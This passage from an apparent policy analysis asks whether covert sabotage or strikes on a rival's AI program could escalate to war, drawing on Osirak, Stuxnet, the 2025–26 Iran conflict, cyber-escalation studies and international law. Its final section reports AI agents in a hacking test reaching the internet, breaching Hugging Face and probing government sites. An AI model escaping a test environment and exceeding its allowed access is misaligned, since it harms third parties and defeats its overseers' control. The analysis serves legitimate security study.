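The Indian plan may have been the most dangerous. Fuhrmann thinks war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if Indira Gandhi had carried it out. Each country could threaten the other's nuclear sites, and in 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack them. The American plans of 1994 also carried a serious risk of war. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later recalled that officials had been prepared to take that risk to stop North Korea's program. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006.

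### Osirak and the program that came after it

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israeli leaders had feared that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that inaction would have led to another Holocaust.

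Iraq did not strike back directly. It had invaded Iran the previous September and could hardly fight a second war at the same time. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid, but Israel suffered little lasting punishment, so the attack was a success judged by the immediate response.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had no organized nuclear weapons program before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Some officials were interested in the option, but the effort lacked money and clear political backing. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons while French technicians and international inspectors were watching. After the attack, Saddam Hussein committed far more people and money to a secret program that concentrated on enriching uranium. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was getting close to being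 able to build a bomb.

A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that an attack can drive a nuclear program underground and give the outside world a false sense of security. Both happened in Iraq, where foreign governments did not learn how large the new program had become until inspectors arrived after the 1991 war.

Defenders of the raid can reply that it removed Iraq's easiest source of plutonium, and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Fuhrmann believes that past strikes delayed the programs they targeted, though he acknowledges that scholars dispute how effective the Osirak strike was. The disagreement is partly about what Iraq would have done without the attack. The raid gained Israel time if Saddam was certain to seek a bomb anyway, but if he was undecided, it may have led him to seek one.

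An attack on an AI program could backfire in the same way. If China destroyed an American company's data center, Washington might put the country's best researchers into a single state project and hide much of its work, leaving China with a rival that was more determined and harder to monitor.

A civilian purpose may not protect a facility from attack. Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which West German companies had been building.

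### Syria's silence

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had secretly built in the desert at al Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor was not yet operating. Israel had first asked the United States to destroy it. President Bush wrote in his memoirs that the air force could easily have done so, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would have caused "severe blowback".

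Israel bombed the Syrian reactor itself and did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. Israeli officials calculated that silence would make it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate, because he would not have to admit what he had lost. Assad denied that there had been a reactor, and Syria bulldozed the remains. Few foreign governments condemned the raid.

As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor, and civil war broke out in 2011. Of all the attacks on nuclear programs, this one probably came closest to achieving what the attacker wanted, which was a long delay with no retaliation. But the conditions were unusual. Syria had one essential site, was much weaker than Israel, and had broken its own commitments by hiding the reactor. A government can't pretend that a large commercial data center never existed, because its customers would be offline and its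 owner's share price would be falling. Silence would be easier after covert sabotage of a training run, which a company could blame on a technical fault.

### Stuxnet and covert sabotage

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it, though neither has formally said so. They wanted to slow Iran's program without bombing it, and American officials also hoped to persuade Israel that bombing was unnecessary.

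Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. Stuxnet made the machines spin too fast and later slowed them almost to a stop, while sending the plant's operators recordings of normal readings, so the engineers had reason to suspect faulty parts or their own mistakes. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the basis for the 11 percent estimate. Some of those machines may have broken down for ordinary reasons, since Iran's centrifuges were unreliable before the attack.

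Officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Outside analysts who followed Iran's output thought it was much shorter, because the plant's total production of enriched uranium kept growing through 2010. Even if the officials were right, Iran still had a program large enough for Israel and the United States to bomb fifteen years later.

Iran did not respond with missiles or air strikes. In 2011 and 2012, hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to the Iranian government flooded the websites of American banks with traffic to knock them offline. In August 2012, malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran for that too.

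Analysts disagree about whether these attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet. The timing fits, and Iran expanded its cyber forces after discovering the malware. But the United States and Europe were also tightening sanctions on Iranian banks and oil, and other malware had wiped computers at Iran's oil ministry a few months before the attack on Aramco. These events could also explain why the targets were banks and an oil company. If the attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet, the response took a year or more and partly hit a third country.

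The United States also tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea, according to a 2015 Reuters report. The attempt failed because the hackers couldn't reach the isolated computers that ran the weapons program. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons, so one nuclear power appears to have tried to sabotage a weapons program on another's territory. North Korea isn't known to have responded militarily, but the attempt also did no known damage.

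### From a twelve-day war to a longer one

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defenses, senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The Israeli government said that Iran was close to being able to build a nuclear bomb. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel over the following days. On June 22 the United States joined the attack. It dropped its heaviest conventional bombs on the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and struck the sites at Natanz and Isfahan. Iran gave advance warning and then fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire took effect on June 24.

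For several months, the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites looked like evidence that even an open attack on a well-defended program could end in a short, contained war. President Trump declared that the sites had been "obliterated". An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's program back by only a few months, and the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years.

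Nobody outside Iran can now check either estimate. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent that weapons require. By the IAEA's usual measure, that could yield roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported in November 2026 that the fate of this stockpile was still unknown. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had not returned to the other main sites.

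IAEA inspectors have never seen at least one of Iran's nuclear facilities. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and that inspectors were due to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran argues that it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks on its facilities, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

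The attackers destroyed a lot of equipment but could then see much less of the program. As Debs and Monteiro's work on hidden investment would suggest, this gave them a new reason to attack on suspicion. In February 2026, eight months after the strikes, Trump claimed that Iran had restarted its nuclear program.

On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again during negotiations over the program. They carried out hundreds of air strikes and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies across the region, and it blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Several Gulf states attacked Iran in response. Ceasefires in April and June did not last.

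More than nine months later, the conflict showed no sign of ending. CBS News' *Live Updates* for early December 2026 describe an American blockade of Iranian ports, continuing attacks on ships, and talk of new Israeli strikes. Iran insisted that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that mediators were still trying to restart negotiations.

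The nuclear program was one of several causes of this war. American explanations also included regime change and Iran's killing of protesters, and Israel had been fighting Iran's allies since 2023. But in November, Trump and Vice President Vance still gave preventing an Iranian bomb as the main justification. In JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026), Trump says he would do it again because Iran must not have a nuclear weapon.

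This is the strongest example on record of a preventive attack leading to war, though it took two rounds of fighting. Iran responded to the first attack in a limited way, but the strikes didn't end its program or resolve the dispute, and both sides expected to fight again. An attack that only delayed a rival's AI program could have the same result.

Fuhrmann had anticipated much of this in about 2012. Israel had needed to destroy only one site in Iraq and one in Syria, but Iran had at least six that mattered. He also noted that Iran could retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

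### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The 2026 war also included the first military attack on a major cloud company's data centers. On March 1, the day after the first American and Israeli strikes, Iranian drones hit sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to businesses and governments. AWS told customers that drones had directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third facility, in Bahrain. According to the company's account, quoted in Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

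At first it wasn't clear whether Iran had meant to hit Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards then claimed they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS hosted work for the American military there. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor told reporters that the most sensitive military data stays in facilities inside the United States, but that the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other less sensitive material.

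AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in its Emirati region. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* explains that the system could survive the loss of one zone but not a coordinated attack on several. Banks in the Emirates, a ride-hailing company and payment firms reported disruption. Customers elsewhere in the world noticed little, and AWS advised those in the Gulf to move their work to other regions.

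The repairs took far longer than the first reports suggested. Two days after the attack, AWS said its recovery work in the Emirates was making progress. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) found data centers in both countries still offline in mid-September, more than six months later. That same week, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers' data was permanently lost.

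Iran may also have attacked the Bahrain site again. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports a July announcement by the Revolutionary Guards that cruise missiles had hit what the Guards called Amazon's central data infrastructure there. The Guards have often made claims about their attacks without offering evidence, so this announcement alone doesn't establish what they hit.

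The outage of more than six months is the best available evidence of how long a data center may take to recover from a strike, but it is only a rough guide to how an attack would affect AI development. The sites were ordinary cloud facilities, and nobody has suggested that they were training a leading AI model. Amazon was also trying to repair them in a war zone, where it had good reason not to rush expensive equipment into buildings that Iran could hit again. A company in Indiana might rebuild faster, unless it faced the same threat.

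The Gulf attacks are less informative about retaliation because the Emirates and Bahrain, which did attack Iran, were responding to a much wider campaign against their territory, and the United States was already at war. No one can tell how Washington would have reacted if the drones had hit only data centers in peacetime. Iran was punishing its wartime enemies and their partners, and there is no sign that it was trying to prevent a shift in AI power.

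### Weak targets and missing cases

In the peacetime raids, the attackers chose targets that were unlikely to retaliate effectively. Iraq was fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria had little hope of winning a war with Israel in 2007. Governments more often held back when the target could do serious harm. Fuhrmann attributes American restraint toward China and North Korea partly to the expected military losses. Indian officials also worried that other countries would condemn a strike on Pakistan.

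This seems to contradict Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical finding that the prospect of retaliation doesn't deter attackers. Both could be true, because a threatened government may start planning an attack regardless of the consequences and only later decide that they would be too severe. The study counts serious consideration as well as actual attacks, so it can't easily separate these two stages. There have also been so few attacks that the study could miss a real deterrent effect.

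The 2026 war supports the statistical finding. Iran had a large missile force and an obvious way to hurt the world economy, and the United States attacked anyway. Trump later said he had initially expected the price of oil to reach $300 a barrel. He may have been exaggerating, but if not, he went to war expecting an even worse economic shock than the one that came.

The choice of targets also biases the record. Suppose governments consider twenty attacks, ten on weak states, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a major war, and ten on strong states, each with a 60 percent chance. If they carry out only the attacks on weak states, historians will find about one war for every ten attacks. The average risk across all twenty was 35 percent, and the risk for an attack on a strong state was six times the rate in the record. The mild responses to the attacks on Osirak and al Kibar are therefore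 weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond.

Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. Historians may never hear of sabotage that worked if the victim blamed a faulty part, but an attack that starts a war is impossible to miss. There may have been many more successful acts of sabotage than are known. Governments also keep rejected plans secret for decades, so the list of recent attacks that leaders considered is almost certainly incomplete.

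No known case closely resembles an open attack by the United States or China on the other's AI program. The only actual strike on a nuclear-armed state's program in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona. Israel was by then widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The missiles came nowhere near the target, and Israel stayed out of the war under American pressure. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already losing a war against an American-led coalition.

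In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to strike air bases deep inside Russia. By American estimates, the attack destroyed about ten aircraft, including long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded with more missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities but did not use nuclear weapons. However, Russia had already been bombing Ukraine for more than three years, and it still had nearly all of its nuclear arsenal. A country that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenseless would have less reason to show restraint.

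## How an attack could lead to war, whether it succeeds or fails

Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had few good ways to retaliate against Israel, but China and the United States could retaliate against each other in many ways, from sanctions and cyberattacks to missiles. The victim's response, if any, would depend on whether the attack had worked and whether the victim knew who was behind it. The four cases below all use the example of a secret Chinese attempt to ruin a training run at an American company, but most of the reasoning also applies with the roles reversed.

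### The attack works and the victim traces it

Suppose the attack sets the company back eight months, and American intelligence agencies soon become confident that China was responsible. The president will face demands to punish China. He may also want to deter another attack, because Chinese leaders who suffer no consequences could order one as soon as the company restarts. Sanctions, or a cyberattack on something unrelated to AI, might serve both purposes.

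Neither would win back the eight months the United States lost. If it was ten months ahead before the attack, its lead is now two, and the quickest way to restore that lead is to set China back by a similar amount. American officials could see an attack on Chinese data centers as merely restoring their country's earlier lead. But Chinese leaders, who attacked because they feared falling behind, would be ten months behind again, with the same reason to attack as before.

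A matching response may also be hard to arrange. Hackers often need months to get into a well-defended network and learn how it works. If American agencies had no access to the right Chinese sites when the attack came, the president would have to wait or use weapons that were ready sooner, such as missiles.

He would also have good reasons to hold back. A war would harm the country far more than an eight-month delay in AI. Proving the case in public could be awkward, because victims of cyberattacks often can't publish their evidence without exposing weaknesses they haven't fixed or showing how they detect intruders (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*). If China denied everything, Washington could use the uncertainty as an excuse to do little. An open missile strike would remove that excuse and would probably kill Americans.

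### The attack works but looks like a fault

A government can't retaliate for an attack it doesn't notice. Before anyone discovered Stuxnet, Iran fired nuclear scientists over the unexplained centrifuge failures, as Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) recount in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*.

In their formal model, the attacker secretly makes a project look less promising than it is, while sanctions or other open pressure make the project expensive to continue. The victim may then give up without knowing that anyone interfered. This might be easier for the United States to do to China than the reverse. American export controls already make it harder for Chinese companies to get the best chips, and hidden sabotage might convince one of them that a good training method doesn't work.

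Undetected sabotage is the best outcome for an attacker that wants to avoid war, but it may be discovered later. Stuxnet spread beyond Iran because of a coding error, and security experts in Belarus discovered it. A government that uncovers old sabotage may suddenly learn, in the middle of an unrelated crisis, that a rival has set its AI program back by months. But by then the evidence may be weak, and retaliation can't recover the lost time.

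Sometimes the victim will recognize sabotage but not know who did it. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to imaginary cyberattacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, in which intelligence sources were 70 percent certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40 percent certain that Britain was responsible for another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the effect depended on the suspect. The public might therefore accept weaker evidence against China than against an ally. If a president retaliated against China at 70 percent certainty, there would be a 30 percent chance that China was not responsible, in which case its leaders would believe that the United States had attacked them without cause.

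### The attack fails and the victim traces it

A failed attack may be the most dangerous outcome for the attacker. Suppose a Chinese attack delays an American company by only a few days, and the company goes back to a saved copy and still expects to finish its model. The United States is as strong as before, and it now knows that China is willing to attack. But Washington has little damage to avenge and no lost lead to win back, so it could settle for a protest or sanctions.

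But American officials would expect another attempt. They could speed up the work, for instance by cutting short safety tests so that the model is ready in six weeks instead of ten. They could hide the work, as Iraq did after the bombing of Osirak. Or they could strike the bases and networks that China would need for its next attack, which would be pre-emption if they believed that attack was imminent.

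China's position would be worse too. It would still face the shift in power it had tried to stop, and its rival would be angrier and more alert. Chinese hackers might have other ways into American systems, but they would lose these as engineers searched for intruders. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call a similar difficulty the cyber commitment problem. A secret way into a rival's network does not last long, so a state has a reason to use it, together with its other forces, before it disappears. A failed attack could therefore quickly lead to a larger one.

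### The attack fails and the victim can't trace it

The victim may mistake the attack for a technical fault, because large training runs break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model in 2024, or nearly eight a day. An engineer who found one more would probably restart the run without investigating further.

Because real faults are so common, officials could also mistake one for sabotage. If relations with China were bad and a training run failed three times in a week, they might suspect sabotage when the cause was a faulty batch of chips. They might also blame the wrong country for a real attack. Russia, for example, could attack an American company with tools that investigators associate with Chinese hackers.

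If Washington then retaliated against China, Chinese leaders, knowing they were innocent, might think the United States had invented the accusation. They would respond to what they saw as a first attack, and neither government would believe it had started the conflict. The best argument for patience is that a failed attack does little harm, so the victim can usually wait safely for better evidence. But it may feel unable to wait if it expects the next attempt within days.

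### Why one attack may lead to more

Most covert sabotage would delay an AI program by a few months at best. An attacker that needs a two-year delay must therefore sabotage the program repeatedly, and each attempt gives the victim another chance to catch the attacker.

Suppose the victim has a 50 percent chance of tracing each attempt, and a traced attempt has a 20 percent chance of leading to war. Each attempt then carries a 10 percent risk of war (0.5 × 0.2), and five independent attempts carry a combined risk of about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). If each attempt delays the victim's program by two months, the attacker accepts that combined risk for a ten-month delay.

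Real attempts would not be independent. The main uncertainty might be whether the victim is willing to go to war over sabotage at all. If there were a 20 percent chance that the American government would go to war over any sabotage it traced, and an 80 percent chance that it never would, the overall risk of war from five attempts would be only about 19 percent, even though the government would have about a 97 percent chance of tracing at least one. In that case, if one attack was traced and war did not follow, the attacker could safely continue.

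Alternatively, anger may build with each attack. Investigators who trace one attack may find evidence of earlier ones, and a president who ignored the first may not be able to ignore the fourth. If the chance that a traced attack leads to war rises by ten points with every attempt, from 20 percent for the first to 60 percent for the fifth, the total risk of war over the five attempts is about 68 percent. After two or three attacks without serious retaliation, Chinese leaders could easily believe that the United States would never fight, even though it was becoming more likely to.

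Vićić and colleagues identify another reason to repeat hidden attacks. Once a government suspects sabotage, it assumes that its project is going better than the results suggest, so the attacks lose their effect. But if the attacker stopped, the results would improve while the government was still allowing for sabotage, and it would become overconfident and push ahead even harder. In the extreme case, the attacker has to keep using the weapon even though it is no better off than if it had never had it.

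### What studies of cyber conflict have found

There is a good case that cyberattacks rarely lead to war. Data on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 in a Cato Institute paper show that states seldom attempted decisive blows and that attacks did not generally provoke further attacks. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations can even offer governments a way out of a crisis, because leaders can respond to a provocation without using military force.

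Experiments also suggest that people react less strongly to a cyberattack than to a physical attack that does the same harm, a finding that Kreps and the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019. In a survey that they summarize in Good Authority, almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labor market read about an attack on American infrastructure. A presentation by Schneider (2018) lists the scenarios, in which a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on a power plant caused economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout.

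When thousands of Americans died in the scenario, 42 percent of respondents supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may find such attacks less frightening because they involve no bombs or bullets. Still, 42 percent is a lot of support for bombing another country. The respondents were members of the public who faced no consequences, and they read about an attack on a power plant rather than on a project that might decide which country would dominate the world.

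Research on secrecy gives less consistent results:

- Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, found high support for retaliation regardless of an attack's scale. How covert the attack was made the most difference.
- The same researchers surveyed cadets at the US Military Academy for their 2026 paper. Deniable attacks made the cadets more likely to favor escalation, but the responses they preferred were milder.
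- *Denying the Obvious* reports experiments in which even an implausible denial reduced the public's desire to escalate, partly because some people believed it.

Together, these studies suggest that deniable sabotage would bring a milder response than an open strike, but their findings differ on whether it would make retaliation less likely.

In war games, officials have been even more restrained than the public. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* analyzes six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In all six, the American side suffered large cyberattacks, and the organizers told the players who was responsible. No American team retaliated for the attacks, even when their effects in allied countries were comparable to those of nuclear weapons. In five of the games, players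 launched their own cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction.

Schneider warns that the games can't explain this restraint. American players may have felt strong enough to absorb the damage, in which case a weaker country might behave differently. They may also have thought of cyberattacks as similar to nuclear weapons, or failed to react emotionally to a threat they couldn't see. In the sixth game, a team leader who liked taking risks attacked early with cyber weapons and followed up with a large conventional offensive. One unusually aggressive president or general secretary could likewise matter more than how officials behave on average.

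A more recent game shows how cyberattacks could fit into a wider conflict. In *Red Kraken*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) game held on July 21, 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set in the summer of 2027, with China holding exercises that effectively quarantined Taiwan.

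Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI systems or the data they use. A side needed three more tokens than its opponent to win at a target. The agent first hit ports on the West Coast, disrupting them for three to five days. It then added attacks on logistics software and, in its last move, tried to corrupt the data that the Americans' AI systems used to plan shipments. CSIS measured the agent's success mainly by how much time China gained while the United States restored its ports and sorted out its supplies.

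*Red Kraken* is weak evidence about escalation. Its published results don't include any American retaliation or outbreak of war, and CSIS recommends that future exercises vary the risk of escalation. It was also a single game in which China attacked military logistics, not an American AI program. The game is relevant because short delays can be valuable. A three-day delay would matter very little in a race to build superintelligence, but it could matter a great deal if American forces were trying to reach Taiwan.

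### Would restraint survive higher stakes?

The evidence for restraint comes mostly from rivals that were not on the verge of war. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, argues that we cannot infer from findings about ordinary rivalry what happens when states use cyber operations during a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* adds that nobody has experience of such operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Healey and Jervis (2020) reconcile the optimists and pessimists by arguing that cyber conflict can release pressure in relatively peaceful times but can provoke war when war already looks likely.

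The risk of war also depends on the type of target. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* is generally skeptical about cyber escalation, but identifies the greatest risk in operations that seem to affect a state's ability to fight. American officials might put an AI program in that category if they expected it to transform their armed forces. Victims of past cyberattacks could usually repair the damage and be about as secure as before. But a government that thought the first country to build superintelligence would rule the others might doubt it had time for repairs.

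However, the state whose survival is in question may be the attacker rather than the victim. In the example, China attacks because it fears for its independence. The United States starts ten months ahead, loses eight to the attack, and still leads by two, so it has much less reason to risk a nuclear war than a country that expects to be dominated. If it had been only three months ahead, the same attack would put it five months behind, and American leaders might feel the fear that drove China to attack. The usual restraint is therefore least reliable when the race is close and the delay is long enough to change who leads.

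Some evidence suggests that officials would not treat AI as so special. In 2023 CSIS ran crisis games with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security, and varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees a lot of hype in claims that AI could transform deterrence. But the games concerned how far a rival had built AI into its security institutions, and players might react differently to evidence of an intelligence explosion.

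Leaders would probably have to improvise their response to an attack. Harding and Dickson tested American policymakers' responses to a deadly cyberattack and concluded in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that the policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. An adversary can't easily predict how such a government will react, and the government's past restraint may give the adversary false confidence.

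### How the conflict could become nuclear

A missile strike on a data center in Indiana would be an attack on the American homeland. Neither the United States nor China can be sure how the other would respond to a strike on its territory. According to *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021), a state's willingness to strike a nuclear rival's homeland depends partly on where it thinks the line between conventional and nuclear war lies. Some strategists think only a nuclear attack justifies a nuclear response, while others think a conventional or cyber attack could also justify one if it did enough damage.

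China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so under its policy only a nuclear attack would justify a nuclear response. The United States has made no such promise, and its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure. Chinese planners who assumed that the United States followed China's rule could underestimate the risk of nuclear retaliation for destroying a large part of American computing capacity or the power grid. But the United States is unlikely to go directly from losing a few data centers to using nuclear weapons, because that response would be wildly disproportionate and China could retaliate in kind.

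An attacker could also damage nuclear command systems by accident, because a power line, satellite link or communications network may serve both a data center and the armed forces. SIPRI (2026), the peace research institute in Stockholm, expects conventional and nuclear forces to become further entangled. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that malware could spread from non-nuclear to nuclear-related systems, and that a government could mistake spying for an attack. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that states have reasons to enter a rival's nuclear command networks in peacetime to gather intelligence and in wartime to disable its weapons. An officer who finds an intruder in such a network may not be able to tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to disable weapons.

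A government that feared losing its second-strike capability might feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons while it could. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this possibility in a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team governed one of two imaginary nuclear powers of equal strength. The researchers told some teams that they had a cyber weapon likely to stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons, some that the enemy had such a weapon against them, some both, and some neither.

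No team used nuclear weapons in the first, milder crisis. In the second, the enemy had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike:

| What the team had | Share that used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|
| A cyber weapon, with no weakness of its own | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a weakness | 11% |
| A weakness only | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

The vulnerable teams did not rush to use their weapons. Many of their players said the weakness made them more cautious, because they doubted their own missiles would work. The greater danger came from overconfident teams that thought they could disarm the enemy. If the same is true of real governments, a state whose AI is very good at hacking may be more dangerous than the frightened state it threatens.

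The groups were small, so 21 percent of one is only about half a dozen teams. The players also faced no live opponent, and each crisis was over in a few hours. Real leaders who expected to lose their deterrent permanently might not stay so calm.

Vulnerability also led many teams in the game to try to protect their deterrent by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or automated systems. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful attack on the command network, which would have allowed a hacker to start a nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly predicts that states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are more confident that they can retaliate. Several governments have promised that people will keep control of launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues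 doubt that every nuclear power would respect that limit.

All of these dangers would be greater during a crisis over Taiwan. If Chinese hackers entered the power system around an American AI site in a quiet year, officials would probably suspect espionage or sabotage. If they did it while Chinese ships surrounded Taiwan, the same officials might conclude that an invasion was about to begin. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) warns that cyber capabilities create new ways for a crisis between the two countries to become a conventional war. Strikes on bases, satellites and command posts in such a war could then create a risk of nuclear escalation, even if both governments had stopped thinking about the training run.

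### When international law permits force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The Council could do little in a war between the United States and China, because each has a veto.

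A missile strike on a data center would be a use of force and, if it did serious damage, almost certainly an armed attack. The victim could then lawfully respond with necessary and proportionate force. The attacker could not justify the strike by citing the dangers of its rival's AI, because training a model is not an armed attack.

Cyber operations are harder to classify. No treaty defines when one becomes an armed attack, but many governments and lawyers compare its scale and effects with those of physical weapons. Malware that blew up a power station and killed its staff would qualify, and copying a model's weights would not. Sabotage of a training run falls in between, since it could destroy work worth hundreds of millions of dollars without hurting anyone or breaking a machine. Stuxnet did break machines, but the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations,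 reports that its experts could not agree on whether it was an armed attack.

Governments also disagree about how serious an attack must be before the victim may use force in self-defense. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, which justify self-defense. The United States maintains that any illegal use of force can justify it, so it might claim a right to strike back that China did not recognize. The victim of a less serious attack may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal steps, short of force, intended to make the attacker stop. Hacking the attacker in return could be one.

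In 2021 NATO said that the cumulative effect of significant cyber activities might amount to an armed attack. By that reasoning, several acts of sabotage could together justify a military response even if none would alone. Article 51 also covers collective self-defense, so American allies could join that response.

Governments and lawyers have long disputed whether the Charter's words "if an armed attack occurs" allow a state to act first. Some take the words literally. Others accept anticipatory self-defense, meaning force against an imminent attack. They often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

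China's attack in the example would fail that test, because the United States was not about to attack. Chinese leaders could argue that stopping the training run was their last chance to protect their country. In 2002, the Bush administration argued for a looser definition of imminence for threats from terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and a frightened government could try to extend that argument to superintelligence. But most states reject preventive war, and few would want to give their rivals such a broad excuse to attack.

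### AI agents that no government sent

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI models in a test of their hacking skills had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. According to CSIS, they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to achieve the test's original objective. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer. No state ordered either operation.

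If such agents entered the network of a Chinese ministry or AI company, investigators in Beijing would find a skilled intrusion from a leading American AI company. They would have reason to doubt that it was an accident, because the White House promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt AI agents for "disruption" as well as defense, as Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes. American investigators would be just as suspicious of a stray Chinese agent, since Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused its Claude Code tool.

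Some clues would point to an accident. A runaway AI agent might attack targets of no value to a spy, or look for something that made sense only as part of a test. But investigators might not recognize these clues quickly, and their conclusions would depend on what they already believed. If a clue were twice as likely after an accident as after an attack that Washington ordered, Chinese analysts who had put the chance of an order at 20 percent would lower it to about 11 percent. If they had started at 70 percent, as they might during a crisis over Taiwan, they would lower it to about 54 percent.

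Washington might not know the truth either. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the July 11–13 attack on Hugging Face. In a similar case, a Chinese official who called a crisis hotline on the second day could receive a sincere but false denial. Governments that had ordered sabotage could also blame a runaway test agent, so Beijing might not believe even an honest admission.

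## Whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace

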